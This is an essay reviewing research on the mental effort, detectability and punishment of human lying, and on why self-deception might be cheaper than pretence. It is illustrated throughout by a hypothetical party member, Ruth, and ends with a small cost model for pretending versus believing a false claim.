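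None of the 114 experiments that Suchotzki and colleagues analyzed found that lies were reliably faster than truths. They had left out one experiment with an enormous effect in that direction. Volunteers in that experiment pressed "yes" on only a small share of questions, always truthfully, so the rarity of that answer may have slowed their truthful responses.

Part of the delay in lying seems to occur because the truth comes to mind first and interferes with the lie. In one experiment that Suchotzki and colleagues cite, people chose their answers by moving a Nintendo Wii controller. When they lied, their arms first drifted towards the truthful answer. Switching between lying and telling the truth also takes time, but it doesn't explain the whole delay. Lying may also be more emotional than telling the truth.

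These tests leave out most of the tasks in the table. The computer decides when the volunteer lies, she lies by pressing the other key, and she has nobody to convince. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* makes a related criticism, that the experiments lack the self-initiated behaviour of real deception. The ninth of a second is therefore mainly the time it takes to recall the truth, hold it back and switch to the other answer.

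Ruth's kind of lie may take even less effort. *Can You Catch a Liar?* describes an experiment in which 25 people lied by denying true statements and by affirming false ones. The denials took 561 milliseconds on average. The false affirmations took 524, which was not reliably longer than honest answers to the same questions. Ruth mostly affirms something false, though she would have to deny something true if a member asked whether she had doubts. The experiment was small, but it suggests that she should find answering that question harder than repeating p.

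The delay is much harder to find in conversation. Two earlier meta-analyses of interview studies put the effect of lying on response time at d = 0.02 and d = 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that those researchers often used stopwatches, timed only a few answers and didn't ask people to respond quickly. They also accept that the computer result may not generalise to face-to-face conversation. According to *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech*, a meta-analysis of 41 speech studies by Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt found that liars took slightly longer to begin (d = 0.18) and spoke at a slightly higher pitch (d = 0.27). The other seven features it examined, such as speech errors and pauses, were not reliable signs of lying.

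### Practice and preparation

Walczyk and colleagues predict that a lie gets easier as the liar rehearses it, and harder the more firmly the truth is fixed in her mind. The evidence on rehearsal is mixed. In Sporer and Schwandt's analysis, liars who had time to prepare were no longer reliably slower than truth-tellers to begin speaking. But *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) found that the gap in response time between lying and telling the truth stayed the same however prepared people were to lie. An experiment with 44 people in *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution* found no systematic change in the gap over the session. The number of questions made no clear difference in Suchotzki and colleagues' meta-analysis either.

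These results may be compatible. Preparing for a conversation lets a liar compose her sentence in advance instead of while her hearer waits. A liar who only presses a key has no sentence to compose. She still faces the conflict with the truth, and an hour or so of practice may not be enough to remove it.

How often a person lies may matter more. In the Sheffield Lie Test, lying tends to slow volunteers more when they answer most of the questions truthfully. *When deception becomes easy* compared people who lied frequently, people who mostly told the truth and a control group. Lying slowed all three groups by about the same amount on questions that came with a reminder of the task. The groups differed only on questions without a reminder, which suggests that occasional liars are slow partly because they lose track of the task.

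She also has a strong reason to lie well. Suchotzki and colleagues found a smaller gap in studies where researchers told people to lie as convincingly as possible. They analysed 17 further experiments separately because the volunteers had learned how the test worked or how to beat it. In those experiments the gap almost disappeared (d = 0.13), and what remained could easily be due to chance. Volunteers can also close the gap by answering slowly when they tell the truth, so this result doesn't show that lying had become easy for them.

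### Giving liars more to do

If lying uses up much of a person's attention, a second task should hurt liars more than honest people. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, tested this by combining 21 reaction-time experiments with 792 participants. Some of the experiments made people remember a string of letters while they answered. Others used a foreign language, a tight deadline or a night without sleep. The average times, in milliseconds, were:

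| | Truths | Lies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added load | 1,019 | 1,205 | 186 |
| Added load | 1,054 | 1,201 | 147 |

The load slowed truthful answers but barely affected lies, so the gap between them shrank. Only two experiments found the larger gap that the theory predicts, while eight found a smaller one. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that the load interferes with retrieving the truthful answer. Lies were still slower than truths with or without the load, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. But the smaller gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that a liar is already close to her mental limit.

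A liar has to do more of the tasks in the table in an interview, because he has to tell somebody a story. In the experiment by Vrij and colleagues, 40 students played a game of Connect 4 while other people came in and out of the room, and then learned that ten pounds had gone missing from a wallet. Another 40 took the money and never played, but read a description of the game and had to pretend they had been there. A uniformed police officer interviewed all 80, who expected to receive ten pounds if they convinced him. Half of each group told the story in the normal order and half told it backwards, starting with their arrival in the interview room.

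Vrij and colleagues looked for 14 signs that they expected the extra effort of lying to produce. When people told the story in the normal order, liars differed from truth tellers in only one of these signs, moving their hands and fingers less. When people told it in reverse order, the liars mentioned fewer things they had heard (5.4 on average, against 9.0), spoke more slowly (142 words a minute, against 164) and made more speech errors. They also showed several other signs, including more blinking, which Vrij and colleagues attributed to nervousness.

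They then showed some of the recordings to 55 police officers. Those who watched stories told in the normal order identified 42 per cent of the lies, and those who watched stories told in reverse identified 60 per cent. Overall accuracy, counting truths as well as lies, was 46 and 58 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so some of the improvement reflects the officers' poor performance on the normal stories.

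Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, re-analysed a favourable meta-analysis by Vrij and two colleagues. They concluded that the cognitive approach's advantage over ordinary interviews was much smaller than it had seemed, because accuracy in the ordinary interviews was unusually low and the strongest support came from the least reliable data.

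Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, did a new meta-analysis of human observers. It covered added load and other ways of making lying harder, such as asking unexpected questions. Observers were right 60 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after a correction for bias. Those who didn't know what to look for scored 52 per cent, while those told which cues to watch scored 76 per cent. Mac Giolla and Luke warn that the studies varied a great deal, that disappointing results may have gone unpublished, and that there was little research on liars who know the method.

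The reverse-order technique has since failed a direct test. In a preregistered study, *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025) repeated a later study by Vrij and other colleagues, in which people lied and told the truth about a route they had taken. Vrij and Leal (2023) replied that the people in the new study were less motivated, and that observers recruited online may not have paid attention. But they agreed that interviewers shouldn't use reverse order to overload liars, and said they had reached this conclusion some years before. They still believe in the principle, but admit they have had difficulty turning it into a useful method.

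Others doubt that anyone has tested the principle properly. Neequaye (2022), in *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, examined 24 publications and found that they reused the same justifications unsystematically, so it is unclear which one a severe test should target. Researchers who count details in a story also have many choices about what to count, and according to *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2026), this flexibility can produce false positives.

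Liars may feel strain even when observers see none. People regularly report that lying takes more effort than telling the truth. Still, the lying students in the normal-order interviews, who had read their story beforehand, gave a whole false account to a police officer with money at stake, and hardly differed from honest people on the signs that Vrij and colleagues measured.

### From one lie to years of pretence

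To lie, Ruth only has to repeat a claim and a few arguments that she hears at every branch meeting, which is easier than inventing an alibi. Vrij and Leal say that liars prefer simple stories because these are easier to tell and to keep consistent, and "they rigged it" is a very simple story.

Her honest answer might take more work. Vrij and colleagues accept that telling the truth can be harder than lying when the truth is hard to recall, and the same may apply when it is hard to put into words. Perhaps Ruth thinks that one polling station closed early, that this was probably incompetence, and that it couldn't have changed the result. To say so, she would have to remember the details, judge how sure she is and choose her words carefully in front of people who disagree. Deciding to lie can also be easy. Suchotzki and colleagues mention experiments in which people could make money by cheating,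 and cheated more when they were tired or short of time.

Lying by omission should be easier still. If Ruth keeps quiet while the others talk about p, she doesn't have to make up a sentence or remember it later, although her silence may make them suspicious. Paltering takes more thought because she has to find a true statement that will mislead the person who asked.

Someone who professes a belief she doesn't hold 20 times a week for five years tells 5,200 lies. If each statement takes her 115 milliseconds longer than it would take a believer, the total delay is about ten minutes. If years of pretence are hard, the difficulty must come from tasks that the reaction-time tests don't measure.

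Having to remember the story may be one reason lying takes effort, but it may be a smaller task than it sounds. When a member asks Ruth about something new, she can usually work out what a believer would say, and she will give much the same answer next time. She has to memorise only what she has made up about herself. If she once claimed to have seen a van outside the counting hall at midnight, she needs to remember that claim and who heard it.

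Keeping her audiences apart could be much harder. Ruth's sister knows about her doubts. If the sister comes to the branch picnic, Ruth has to steer her away from the branch chair, listen to other people's conversations and have an explanation ready. A believer might argue with her sister at the picnic, but she wouldn't have to prevent the argument. Ruth also has to watch her manner whenever a member might be present, even when nobody mentions the election and she tells no lies, and a test that times her answers can't measure this effort.

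The laboratory experiments in these meta-analyses didn't follow people who kept up a false belief for months. They also compared liars with people telling the truth, whereas Ruth should be compared with someone who sincerely believes the same falsehood. This probably makes little difference for a single answer, since the delay seems to come from a conflict between what a person says and what she thinks. It might matter over several years, because holding a false belief can also take mental effort, such as explaining away the next court ruling.

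Telling a single lie of this kind therefore probably takes Ruth a fraction of a second longer than telling the truth, or somewhat more if she has to invent something on the spot. Keeping it up could take little effort if nearly everyone she knows belongs to the branch, but it could be exhausting if she moves every day between people who expect different things of her. Anyone who argues that believing p would save her a great deal of effort has to assume something like the second situation and estimate the saving from the task analysis, because the reaction-time studies don't measure it.

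## Detection, punishment and reluctance to lie

Even if pretending takes Ruth little thought, she may have other reasons to avoid it. The members could find out that she doubts p and punish her for lying about it. She might also dislike lying to them, whether or not anyone finds out.

### How well people spot lies

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined research from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths. Police officers and other professionals did no better than anyone else.

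Suppose a member thinks that half the people who say p are lying, and Ruth then seems dishonest to him when she says it. By these figures, 47 per cent of liars would seem dishonest to him, but so would 39 per cent of sincere people. He should therefore raise the probability that she is lying from 50 per cent to 47/(47 + 39), or 55 per cent. If he had started by thinking that one in ten was lying, he should raise it only from 10 to 12 per cent. If one in ten really was lying and he accused everyone who seemed dishonest, 88 per cent of those he accused would be sincere.

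Observers might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because the signs of lying are few and weak. According to Timothy Levine (2018), people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. But when DePaulo and colleagues (2003) reviewed 158 possible signs in *Cues to Deception*, most had no clear connection with lying, and liars made about as much eye contact as people telling the truth. The median effect was small (d of about 0.10). If a sign with that effect size follows a bell curve, an observer who used it to sort equal numbers of lies and truths would be right about 52 per cent of the time. Liars also tended to give fewer details, and although that effect was larger (d = 0.30), an observer who relied on it would still be right only about 56 per cent of the time.

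Even these figures may be too high. In *Lessons from Pinocchio*, Timothy Luke (2019) simulated what happens when researchers run small studies and journals mostly publish the striking results. He concluded that this could greatly inflate the reported effects, and that we can't tell from the existing studies which of the signs are real.

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond compared two explanations for why people miss lies. Either observers rely on the wrong signs, or liars and truth-tellers behave too similarly. They found that people say they watch the eyes but hardly do so when they judge. Observers become suspicious mainly when a speaker seems incompetent or ambivalent, and the signs that influence their judgements largely match the signs that liars show. They fail mostly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly. If that is right, teaching observers what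 to look for would not help much.

### Believing by default

Levine explains the low accuracy differently, though his explanation is compatible with Hartwig and Bond's. According to his truth-default theory, people normally believe what others tell them, and consider whether it might be a lie only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that doesn't fit the facts, or a warning from somebody else. This would explain why observers recognise truths more often than lies, even when experimenters ask them to look for lies.

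Believing by default is a reasonable policy if most people are honest. Experimenters usually present equal numbers of lies and truths, so someone who believes everything is right half the time. If only one statement in ten were a lie, he would be right 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, an observer who recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths would be right only 60 per cent of the time, because he would doubt so many honest people. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this difference between the laboratory and ordinary life.

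The policy of trusting what people say fails when lies are common in a particular setting and the observer doesn't know it. Members who have learned to trust people in ordinary conversation will also trust Ruth when she professes p, even though the branch rewards her for professing it. A motive to lie is one reason for suspicion, but members who accept p themselves may not look for one.

### How lies come out

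When people discover a lie, it seems they rarely do so from the liar's manner alone. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a time when they had discovered that someone had lied to them. The students had usually learned of the lie from other people or from physical evidence, and sometimes the liar had confessed. Very few had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. Discovery often took days, weeks or months.

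Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero (2015) asked police officers and members of the public how one can tell that somebody is lying, and they mentioned behaviour. When asked how they had actually discovered a lie in the past, they gave much more prominence to evidence and information from others.

These studies rely on memory, and people may forget that a nervous answer first made them check. They also omit lies that nobody discovered. In a diary study by DePaulo and colleagues (1996), college students reported telling about two lies a day, and people from the wider community about one. Neither group worried much about being caught. But most of those lies were trivial, and few of the liars had to keep them up for years.

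If Ruth sincerely believes p, facts about the election could still prove her wrong, but they would not show that she was insincere. If she is only pretending to believe p, evidence of her doubts could also expose her, such as a message telling her sister that the court rulings seemed convincing. A sincere convert may have sent such a message too, before she changed her mind, but she can admit it and explain what persuaded her.

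The difference is clearer when people can easily check a claim. A seller who persuades himself that his car is sound will look honest when he says so, but the buyer will still come back when the engine fails. In the case of p, the branch members have already decided to distrust the courts, so facts about the election are unlikely to do Ruth much harm among them, and her main risk is that someone learns what she thinks.

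### Do people detect lies well enough to favour self-deception?

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that self-deception evolved because people who deceive themselves avoid the signs of conscious deception that might give them away. Their theory depends on how well people detect lies, because avoiding those signs gains little if observers can hardly read them.

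Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that von Hippel and Trivers call people good lie detectors without giving evidence, and that existing research contradicts them. He adds that people who believe their own stories are not lying. Von Hippel and Trivers can accept this second point, since on some accounts a person can deceive without lying.

They answer the first point by arguing that laboratory studies make lying easy. The liars usually have little to lose, and the observers don't know them and can't question them. Vrij finds these reasons unconvincing, but some are stronger than others.

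Von Hippel and Trivers have some support for their claim about stakes. DePaulo and colleagues found that the signs of lying were stronger when liars badly wanted to succeed, especially when they cared about how they would look rather than about money. Ruth wants standing, so she cares about how she looks. But Bond and DePaulo found that people who badly want to be believed also look more deceptive when they are telling the truth. A sincere member who is nervous about her promotion may look as shifty as Ruth, so the other members would see more nervousness without learning much about its cause.

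Acquaintances know how a person normally talks, which should help them notice a change. But they also tend to trust each other, and Bond and DePaulo found that people think the person they are talking to is honest. More usefully, acquaintances know other things about the liar's life and the people in it. Ruth's sister, for example, can tell from such knowledge that Ruth doubts p, without studying her face.

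Questioning does not help much if the questioner only watches how the other person reacts. Levine and Steven McCornack (2001) discuss the probing effect, in which questioners become more inclined to believe the person they have questioned, whether or not that person is lying. Questions work better when the questioner can check the answers against known facts. Hartwig and colleagues (2006) tested this with police trainees and people playing suspects, some of whom had taken a wallet. The interviewers knew of evidence against each suspect, such as fingerprints. Trained interviewers withheld it while they asked about the suspect's movements, and the guilty suspects often denied things that the evidence showed to be true. These interviewers were right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for untrained ones.

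Von Hippel and Trivers are therefore right that laboratory studies leave out some of the ways people catch liars. But those ways depend mostly on facts, whereas their theory says self-deception improves the liar's manner. Volunteers who consciously lie on an experimenter's instructions get away with it about half the time without deceiving themselves.

They could make a better case by emphasising leaks. If Ruth believed p, she would have no doubts to confide to her sister and no private opinion to hide at the picnic, so belief would protect her even if nobody could read her face. The risk of a leak can also add up. If each of 5,200 professions over five years carried an independent one-in-ten-thousand risk of exposure, she would have a 41 per cent chance of being exposed at some point. But most repetitions carry almost no risk, while a few occasions, such as a visit from her sister, carry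 much more. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real risk for pretences of this kind.

### What happens to people who are caught

People who discover a lie often trust the liar less for a long time. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people repeatedly decide, in a game, whether to entrust money to a partner. When the partner kept the money, they stopped trusting him, but trust could recover if he then behaved well for several rounds. When he had also lied to them, trust never fully recovered, even if he apologised and promised to change.

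Some people will pay to punish a liar. In bargaining games run by Terry Boles, Rachel Croson and Keith Murnighan (2000), one player proposed how to divide some money and the other could reject the proposal, which could cost both of them money. Responders who had learned that a proposer lied in an earlier round rejected her offers more often than similar offers from honest proposers. Proposers behaved much the same after being found out.

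People usually respond more mildly to an honest mistake than to a lie, and the law often makes the same distinction. In *Derry v Peek*, which the House of Lords decided in 1889, the directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. In fact, the company needed official consent, which it had expected to get but mostly did not. An investor who lost money sued the directors for deceit. His claim failed because they had honestly believed what they said.

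This supports another claim by von Hippel and Trivers, that self-deception can reduce retaliation if others discover the deception. Someone who believed what she said can truthfully answer that she meant no harm. But this protection is limited, and Parliament responded to *Derry v Peek* the following year by making directors liable for false statements to investors unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them. People apply the same standard informally when they tell someone she should have known better. If Ruth had persuaded herself of p by skipping the court rulings, an outsider might blame her almost as much as if she had lied.

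The branch's other members could punish Ruth for her doubts, for hiding them, or for both. A member who doubted p openly would lose standing but keep a reputation for honesty. If they caught Ruth pretending to believe p, she would lose both, and they might also wonder what else she had lied about.

### How penalties keep cheap words honest

Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom (2001) showed in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language* that honest signals need not cost anything, even when the interests of the signaller and the receiver conflict. It is enough that a dishonest signal would cost the signaller more than it gained. Biologists have often explained honest signals by their cost, because only a strong animal can produce a costly signal of strength, but it is not obvious how this could explain why anyone believes speech, which costs almost nothing to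 produce. If others can sometimes check what a speaker says and will punish her for a lie, then honest speech can be believed even though it costs nothing. A high enough penalty deters everyone from lying, so it never has to be imposed.

Suppose that saying p brings a member standing worth 15 dollars. Facts eventually expose about 5 per cent of pretenders and cast suspicion on one sincere member in a thousand. If the branch imposes a penalty worth 400 dollars on everyone exposed or suspected, a pretender can expect to lose 20 dollars, more than she would gain. A sincere member can expect to lose only 40 cents.

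Suppose instead that the members judge by manner and punish anyone who seems dishonest. By Bond and DePaulo's figures, they would punish 47 per cent of pretenders and 39 per cent of sincere members. A penalty of 35 dollars would just deter pretenders, who would lose 16.45 dollars on average. But sincere members would lose 13.65 dollars on average, leaving them very little of the 15 they gained. A penalty of 40 dollars would deter both groups from speaking. Penalties can keep speech honest at little cost to sincere members only if they are rarely punished by mistake, and members who judge by manner make that mistake too often.

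The branch also weakens its own deterrent by punishing doubt. If Ruth loses 10 dollars' worth of standing by staying silent, because silence makes the members suspicious, her gain from saying p rises from 15 dollars to 25. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty must then exceed 500 dollars to deter her, rather than 300.

### A request with and without a cost of lying

Game theorists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker with different goals. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies the case in which the speaker faces no penalty for lying.

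Suppose Ruth runs the branch's stall at the summer fair. She knows how much money it needs, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 dollars. The treasurer wants to give her exactly what it needs, but she would always like 10 dollars more. If he believed her figure, she would add 10. If he subtracted 10, she would add 20, and so on, so they can't settle on a way of using exact figures.

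Ruth and the treasurer can settle on a vaguer code. Ruth says either "under 30" or "30 or more", and the treasurer gives her 15 dollars or 65, the middle of each range. If the stall needs exactly 30 dollars, she would like 40, which is 25 away from both amounts, so she doesn't mind which she gets. If it needs less than 30, she prefers 15, and if it needs more, she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie. But the treasurer learns very little, and with these numbers no finer code would be stable.

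Navin Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a cost that grows with the size of the lie. Suppose that Ruth's disappointment is the square of the difference between what she gets and what she would like, and that lying costs her the square of the amount by which she exaggerates. If the treasurer subtracts L dollars from every request and she exaggerates by x, her total loss is

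(x − L − 10)² + x².

This is lowest when x is (L + 10)/2. If he subtracts 10, her best exaggeration is also 10, so he gives her exactly what the stall needs. If lying bothered her twice as much, so that the second term were 2x², her exaggeration and his correction would both be 5. In either case, the treasurer learns the exact amount even though every request is false.

This simplified version leaves out the ends of the range. Kartik's own model has a highest possible claim. Speakers near the top have no room to exaggerate, so they all make the same claim, and the listener can't tell them apart. He still learns much more about the other speakers than he could if nothing deterred speakers from lying.

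People can't exaggerate a yes-or-no claim like p, but a cost of lying still helps observers infer beliefs if it is larger for some people than for others. Suppose that half the members believe p and all of these believers say so. The others dislike lying to different degrees, equivalent to costs spread evenly between 0 and 20 dollars. Being taken for a believer with certainty is worth 15 dollars, being taken for one with probability one half is worth 7.50 dollars, and staying silent is worth nothing.

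With these costs, half of the doubters say p, whereas all of them would if lying cost nothing. One doubter therefore says p for every two believers who do, so the members correctly infer that a speaker has a 2/3 probability of believing it. That makes saying p worth 10 dollars, which is enough to tempt the half of the doubters whose cost of lying is below 10 dollars. The members can therefore learn something from what people say even if they never catch or punish anyone, provided that some people really dislike lying.

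### Lying when nobody can check

Economists long assumed that people would lie whenever it paid and nobody could find out. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, devised a simple way to test this. A volunteer rolls a die in private, reports a number, and receives more money for a higher one. The experimenter cannot know whether a particular person lied. But an honest group would report each number about equally often, so the experimenter can tell how far the group's reports differ from the truth.

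*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which people privately observed a random outcome, such as a coin toss, and were paid according to what they reported. The studies had more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn if everybody claimed the maximum, the average was 0.23, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if the maximum was a dollar and honest reports would earn 50 cents on average, a score of 0.23 means people earned about 62 cents on average.

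The amount at stake ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, but it made almost no difference to how much people lied. People who reported more than once lied less, so the restraint doesn't seem to come from inexperience. Results were similar when the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter. However, in *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig pooled 565 experiments, including other kinds of task, and found that dishonesty depended somewhat on the size of the reward and on who else it affected.

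Many liars also didn't lie as much as they could have. In almost every study with six-sided dice, people reported the second-highest number more than one time in six, though someone who only wanted money would always have reported the highest.

### Being honest and seeming honest

Abeler and colleagues considered three broad explanations for people's reluctance to lie: people might dislike lying itself, want others to think them honest, or be influenced by how much they think others lie. Several versions of each could explain the results of the earlier studies, so the researchers ran new experiments with more than 1,600 students.

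In one experiment, each student drew a chip marked 4 or 10 from an envelope and received that many pounds. The share of chips marked 10 was 10 per cent for one group and 60 per cent for the other. The groups differed in size so that the expected number of 4s drawn was the same in each.

| | 10 per cent high chips | 60 per cent high chips |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 146 | 328 |
| Expected to draw a 4 | 131 | 131 |
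| Reported a 4 | 80 | 43 |
| Apparent share of low draws that students lied about | 39% | 67% |

If a dislike of lying were the students' only reason not to lie, the mix of chips should not have affected how often they lied, because someone who had drawn a 4 would gain the same money from the same lie in either group. Students who want to seem honest have a reason to lie more when high chips are common, since a claim to have drawn a 10 is then easier to believe.

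Another experiment changed how many earlier participants students thought had reported a 10. Some students imagined results in which few people reported a 10, and others imagined results in which many did. The first group then estimated that 41 per cent of earlier participants had reported a 10, and the second group estimated 62 per cent. When the students took part themselves, 55 per cent of the first group and 49 per cent of the second reported a 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people lie more because they think others do, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

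In a third experiment, some students drew a number on a computer, which recorded it, and were then supposed to take that many pound coins from an envelope. The experimenter could later compare the number drawn with the coins taken, but did not know who had sat where. These students lied less than others who drew paper chips that nobody could check. They seem to have cared whether someone would know about a lie, even if that person could not tell who had lied. None of them took fewer coins than they were due.

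Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered could explain all these results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. A simple numerical version of one of them also shows why people tell partial lies. A person earns a dollar for each point she reports, loses 3 dollars' worth of satisfaction if she lies, and loses a further amount for seeming dishonest. That amount is the share of liars among people who report the same number, multiplied by her own concern about her reputation, which ranges from 0 to 12. In the model, about 37 per cent of people who report a six are lying, as are 15 per cent of those who report a five, and nobody lies by reporting a lower number. The table shows the outcome of each choice for three people who all rolled a one.

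| Concern about reputation | Reports six | Reports five | Tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first person claims a six, the second claims a five because a six would look too suspicious, and the third tells the truth. The model predicts that 27 per cent of all reports will be sixes, 20 per cent fives and 7 per cent ones, which is close to the results of the real studies.

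### Would the same reluctance hold Ruth back?

Abeler and colleagues cite studies in which people who cheat in these tasks also tend to misbehave at school and travel on public transport without a ticket, so the experiments measure something that matters outside the laboratory. But a volunteer with a die has to report a single number, and she knows whether it is true. Abeler and colleagues point out that people in real life can leave things out or be vague, and can more easily find a story that lets them feel honest. Ruth could stay silent, or she could tell herself that "they rigged it" is only a way of saying that the system is unfair.

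Ruth's wish to seem honest might also work differently from that of the volunteers, who seemed honest by reporting a low number, which cost them money. The branch members think that anyone honest and sensible accepts p, so Ruth seems most honest to them when she says p. Only her own dislike of lying would then discourage her from saying it, unless she also cared what her sister thought of her.

McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, criticise von Hippel and Trivers for ignoring people's moral reluctance to lie. The criticism could strengthen the case for self-deception, because a person who hates lying gains more by believing what she says than one who doesn't mind it. But she may also be less willing to mislead herself, and she can avoid lying by keeping quiet. If most scrupulous doubters in the branch chose silence, the doubters who still said p would mainly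 be people who lie easily, and they would have the least to gain from coming to believe p.

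## When a false belief costs less than a lie

A doubter who keeps quiet avoids lying, but she also gives up the standing that the branch offers. If Ruth wants the standing, she has to pretend to believe p or come to believe it. Several theorists think that believing is often the cheaper course. Their argument has five premises:

1. People reward and punish others for what they take them to believe.
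2. Observers read beliefs well enough that merely professing one often fails.
3. Keeping up a pretence is costly.
4. Some false beliefs cost their holders little, because they seldom affect what the holders do.
5. The way people form beliefs responds to rewards and costs like these.

If all five are true, people will sometimes come to believe falsehoods because pretending to believe them would cost more. Williams thinks unconscious expectations of how others will react are enough to cause this, without any planning. In *Socially adaptive belief* he uses these expectations to explain, among other things, why people invent reasons for their own conduct, think too highly of themselves, and resist evidence that would set them against their group.

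### Persuading people and impressing them

Von Hippel and Trivers mainly consider someone who wants others to believe p itself. A man selling a car wants the buyer to think it is sound, and on their theory he will be more convincing, and avoid the mental effort of lying, if he thinks so too. McKay and colleagues quote a joke that the Victorian prime minister Gladstone, like other politicians, always had a card up his sleeve, but thought the Lord had put it there. Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves show more confidence than they should, which brings them many social advantages.

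A seller who doesn't know that his car's engine is failing can't use that information. Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that self-deceivers solve this problem by dividing the mind, for example by keeping an accurate unconscious memory alongside a false conscious one. Trivers's chapter *Deceit and Self-Deception* likewise defines self-deception as hiding true information in the unconscious, away from the conscious mind. A seller who deceived himself this way might avoid steep hills on the test drive without knowing why. His false belief would harm him less than if he had no access to the truth at all, but a buyer who noticed the route might become suspicious.

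Funkhouser and Williams start from a different observation, that a person's belief changes how others treat her, whether or not they come to share it. Ruth can't persuade her fellow members of p, because they already accept it, but she can gain by letting them see that she accepts it too. Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling* describes the general case, in which every member of a group believes something that outsiders typically do not. A person who wants the group's prestige, protection or material rewards then has an interest in believing it, because members may recognise him as one of their own. Funkhouser's *A tribal mind* (2020) applies the idea to religious belief and climate change denial.

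The belief is also useful to the group. According to Funkhouser, people need to know whom they can trust, who will keep a commitment and who will work with them towards a common goal, and a person's beliefs help them judge all three. He mentions party leaders who spread lies about a disease and then use belief in the lies to tell who is loyal. This test works whether or not anyone learns anything about the disease.

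Trivers's theory and the signalling theory predict different falsehoods. Someone who wants to persuade needs a claim that her hearers will find plausible, while someone who wants to show loyalty may do better with a claim that outsiders find absurd, because few people outside the group would believe it. Ruth might do both by repeating p to old members to show her loyalty and to newcomers to recruit them. Experiments on whether sincere speakers are more persuasive can therefore test Trivers's theory, but they provide little evidence about the signalling theory.

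### Crony beliefs

In his 2016 essay *Crony Beliefs*, on his blog Melting Asphalt, Kevin Simler compares beliefs to a firm's employees. His example is Acme, a property developer in a town where the council gives permits and contracts to companies that hire the councillors' friends and relatives. Acme hires the mayor's nephew, who is hopeless at the job but still worth his salary because the mayor leaves the firm alone. Most employees have to do good work, just as most beliefs have to guide action well. A crony belief is one that a person keeps mainly for the impression it makes on others.

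Simler stresses that a crony belief can be true, and that one belief can both guide decisions and win social approval. For example, a woman's belief that her team is competent helps her decide whether to stay in it and also pleases her colleagues.

His appendix, Melting Asphalt's *Evidence for epistemic cronyism*, asks why people would go to the trouble of believing such things when they could lie. He answers that false beliefs pollute our minds while lies pollute our conversations, and that four things determine which is worse:

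- Length and complexity. A lie will do for a small, single deception. If the deception involves many connected claims, and has to last for years in front of several audiences, it is probably easier to believe it.
- Scrutiny. The more closely others are watching, and the more it matters that they don't find out, the better it is to be sincere.
- Conflict with other beliefs. A claim that clashes with everything else a person thinks is hard to believe. Even if she manages it, her views may be so inconsistent that people suspect her of lying.
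- Consequences for action. Most people can safely believe that chief executives are overpaid, because they will never set an executive's salary. A man whose colleague keeps stabbing him in the back should not come to believe that the colleague is nice. He should know the truth and smile.

### The two costs in numbers

Most of these considerations fit into a small model with invented units. Suppose that pretence and belief would bring Ruth the same reward, so that only the costs differ. Let n be the number of occasions on which she has to keep up the pretence, e the effort that each occasion takes, d the chance that each one exposes her, and L the penalty for exposure. Pretending costs her, on average,

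n × e + [1 − (1 − d)^n] × L.

Her chance of avoiding exposure on one occasion is 1 − d, so her chance of avoiding it on all n occasions is (1 − d)^n. The term in square brackets is the chance that somebody exposes her at least once.

If Ruth believes p, let m be the number of decisions that she bases on it and s her average loss from each. Her false belief costs

m × s.

Now let e be 1, d be 0.01, L be 500 and s be 50. The table shows what pretence costs.

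| Occasions | Effort | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| 100 | 100 | 317 | 417 |

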